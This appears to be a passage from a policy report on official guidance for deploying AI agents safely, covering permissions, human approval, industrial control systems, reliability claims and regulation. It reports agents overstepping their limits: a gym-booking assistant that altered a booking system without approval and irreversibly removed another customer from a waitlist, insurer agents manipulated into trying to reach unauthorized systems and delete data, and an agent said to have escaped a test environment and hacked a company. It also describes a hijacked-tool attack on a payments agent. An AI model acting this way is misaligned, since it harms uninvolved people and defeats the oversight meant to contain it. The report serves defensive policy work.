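On May 1, 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advice that is more restrictive than the financial regulators' position. The advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency among the six, repeated the advice on access in its announcement. The agencies also suggest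 considering alternatives to an agent, including eliminating a repetitive process that has little value.

In one of their invented scenarios, a company uses an agent to approve purchases. To save time, it gives the agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at installation. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's powers, including approving payments. The logged actions look like a trusted agent's normal work, so nobody notices for some time.

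Several of the agencies' recommendations would reduce this risk. The company would check the agent's permissions at every request, give each agent its own identity and keep agents from altering their own logs. It would introduce an agent in stages, adding access and autonomy as evidence accumulates and removing them after failures. By default, an uncertain agent would stop and refer the matter to a person, which Wang and colleagues call safe termination.

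The agencies suggest that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and they want a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. Cybersecurity Dive quotes "system resets, network egress [data leaving the network] or deletion of critical records" as their examples of actions where a mistake has serious consequences. Approval by several agents is the weaker safeguard, because agents that share a model may all approve the same mistake.

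The agencies also want firms to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until standards and evaluation methods mature. They recommend that firms be able to audit and reverse an agent's work, and that firms keep earlier versions of the agent so they can return to one that behaved well. Returning to an earlier version does not restore the records that the faulty version changed or recover the money it sent.

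The Australian government has a technical standard for agents in public agencies. Its *Agentic AI addendum introduction* calls for kill switches, rollback and a way to return to the last known safe state, but none of these would recall a payment that has already been sent.

In August 2026, an Australian case showed how hard it can be to recognise a low-risk task. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant asked to book gym classes. It changed the booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. In its notice about the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks and have a person review their actions.

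Almost anyone would consider booking a gym class a low-risk task. The harm came from what the agent was able to do while carrying it out, and it affected a customer who had nothing to do with the request. A company that follows the agencies' advice should therefore assess every action an agent can take, as well as the task itself.

### Power grids and industrial plants

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operators of power grids, water plants and factories use some operational technology to prevent injuries and explosions, so the agencies are more cautious about AI there than in office systems. They advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions, and they hold people responsible for safety whatever an AI system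 recommends.

The principles call for fail-safe mechanisms that let the AI fail without disrupting critical operations. Operators should include AI failures in their safety procedures and incident response plans. The agencies also favour sending data out of the control network for the AI to analyse, which avoids giving the AI a permanent connection back in. Recovery depends on staff who can still run the plant without the AI, so the agencies warn against letting manual skills decline.

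Some researchers would go further and keep language models purely advisory in grids and plants. A model could suggest which pump to inspect, for example, but a person or a conventional controller would make every change. The main objection is that people may respond too slowly. This objection is weak for the fastest faults because conventional equipment already handles them, as when a protective relay disconnects a damaged power line in a fraction of a second, before a language model could process the alarm. The objection is stronger for problems that develop over minutes across a large network, when operators may face hundreds of alarms at once.

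Bad changes can still get through when the model only advises, because operators can develop approval fatigue. Independent controls on the equipment, such as a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, still work if both the model and the operator are wrong. They can't prevent every kind of damage, but they make an advisory model much safer than one that can change the controls.

### Limiting a claim of reliability

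A company that follows the general advice to use agents for low-risk tasks must still decide what evidence would justify giving an agent more authority. The Agent Reliability Profile, proposed in October 2026, addresses part of this problem by tying any claim that an agent is reliable to four conditions: the agent's level of autonomy, the setting, the class of action and the controls in place.

If a company's agent has paid thousands of invoices correctly, a profile might limit the claim of reliability to payments of up to $5,000, to existing suppliers, from one accounting system, with an idempotency key on each request and a clerk's approval for changed bank details. If the company raises the limit to $50,000 or drops the clerk's approval, it can no longer rely on the old claim and needs new evidence.

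A claim should also name the harness, because GPT-5.2's behaviour in Chen, Liu and colleagues' legal tasks depended heavily on which harness it used.

Profiles could require a lot of testing. Three levels of autonomy, four settings, five classes of action and two sets of controls make 120 combinations. If each combination needed about 3,000 actions without harm to support a harm rate below one per thousand, testing them all would take 360,000 actions. Most companies would need only a few of these combinations, and they would know that they had no evidence for the rest. The profile also does not specify how reliable an agent has to be. One harmful action in a thousand might be acceptable for restarting test servers but not for deleting customer records.

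### Principles or measurable requirements

Industry groups generally prefer principles to detailed prescriptions. UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks and other financial firms, argues that new regulation and guidance "should not be introduced prematurely". It wants supervisors to focus on specific points of uncertainty, in proportion to the risk, and to consult firms that understand the technology. Otherwise, it argues, regulation could slow the development of useful agents.

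Good arguments support this position. A fixed limit of $5,000 per payment would stop a bank's treasury department from working, but it would let an agent at a small shop empty the shop's account. Technology also changes faster than regulation. A rule written for the agents of early 2025 might have required human approval every few steps, which would make little sense for models that now complete tasks lasting many hours.

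General principles are weak because a firm can claim to follow them whatever its agent does. "Appropriate human oversight" could describe a manager who examines ten unusual payments a day or one who clicks "approve" a thousand times. Impact tolerance is a reasonable compromise because the firm chooses its own limit but has to write it down, test it and defend it to a supervisor. Regulators could do the same for agents by requiring each firm to state the largest loss an agent could cause before someone stopped it.

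One insurer wants measurable classes of incidents and near misses. Insurers cannot price a risk that nobody counts consistently. Counting near misses is especially useful when serious harm is rare. If a payments agent causes one large loss in two years, its owner learns little from the count of losses. But if approval gates stopped 40 wrong payments last month and 15 this month, the drop may indicate an improvement.

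The lower number could also mean that the gates missed more or that the agent made fewer requests, so the company would still need to audit a sample of the allowed payments. A regulator that rewarded low near-miss counts would give firms a reason not to look for near misses. Firms would report more honestly if they faced no penalty for near misses they found themselves.

Most of these proposals deal with one firm at a time. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the FSB (2026) in its *Response to Consultation* that the draft's list of risks was comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". A list at that level leaves out harm that arises only when many firms' agents act together, as in Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes. Only an exchange or a regulator could deal with that risk.

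### Numbers and evidence

The advice on agents described here, from the FSB and the cyber agencies, sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum rate of harmful changes, a largest payment that an agent may make alone, or a longest acceptable detection delay. The five-second alerts, the 7% market halt and DORA's reporting deadlines are binding, but officials wrote them for trading programs, markets and computer systems in general, so complying with them does not show that a firm's payments agent is safe enough.

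The missing numbers reflect the evidence available to the authorities. The FSB based its draft on earlier official reports, research, news coverage, and discussions with financial firms and their suppliers, and added case studies of firms' experience. DIGIT describes a case in which a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems they were not authorized to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The case is good evidence that such an attack can work and that testing can reveal it, but the account doesn't report how often the attacks worked or compare different controls.

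The cyber agencies rely mainly on established security practice and illustrate the risks with invented scenarios. That is reasonable for advice such as giving each agent only the access it needs, because excess permission recurred in the incidents described earlier. Their advice on having several agents approve an action has much less support. Recent accidents have also influenced policymakers. Reuters mentions an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A single incident like this can justify a precaution, but it is not evidence of how often the precaution would be needed.

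British regulators may be best placed to collect better evidence. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws its examples of good and poor practice partly from supervision and from a programme called AI Live Testing, and the FCA also helps firms develop and test agents. If firms in such trials measured how many changes per thousand were harmful, for each type of change, the FCA could publish the rates, compare firms that use different approval triggers, and recommend a figure to replace "a certain value".
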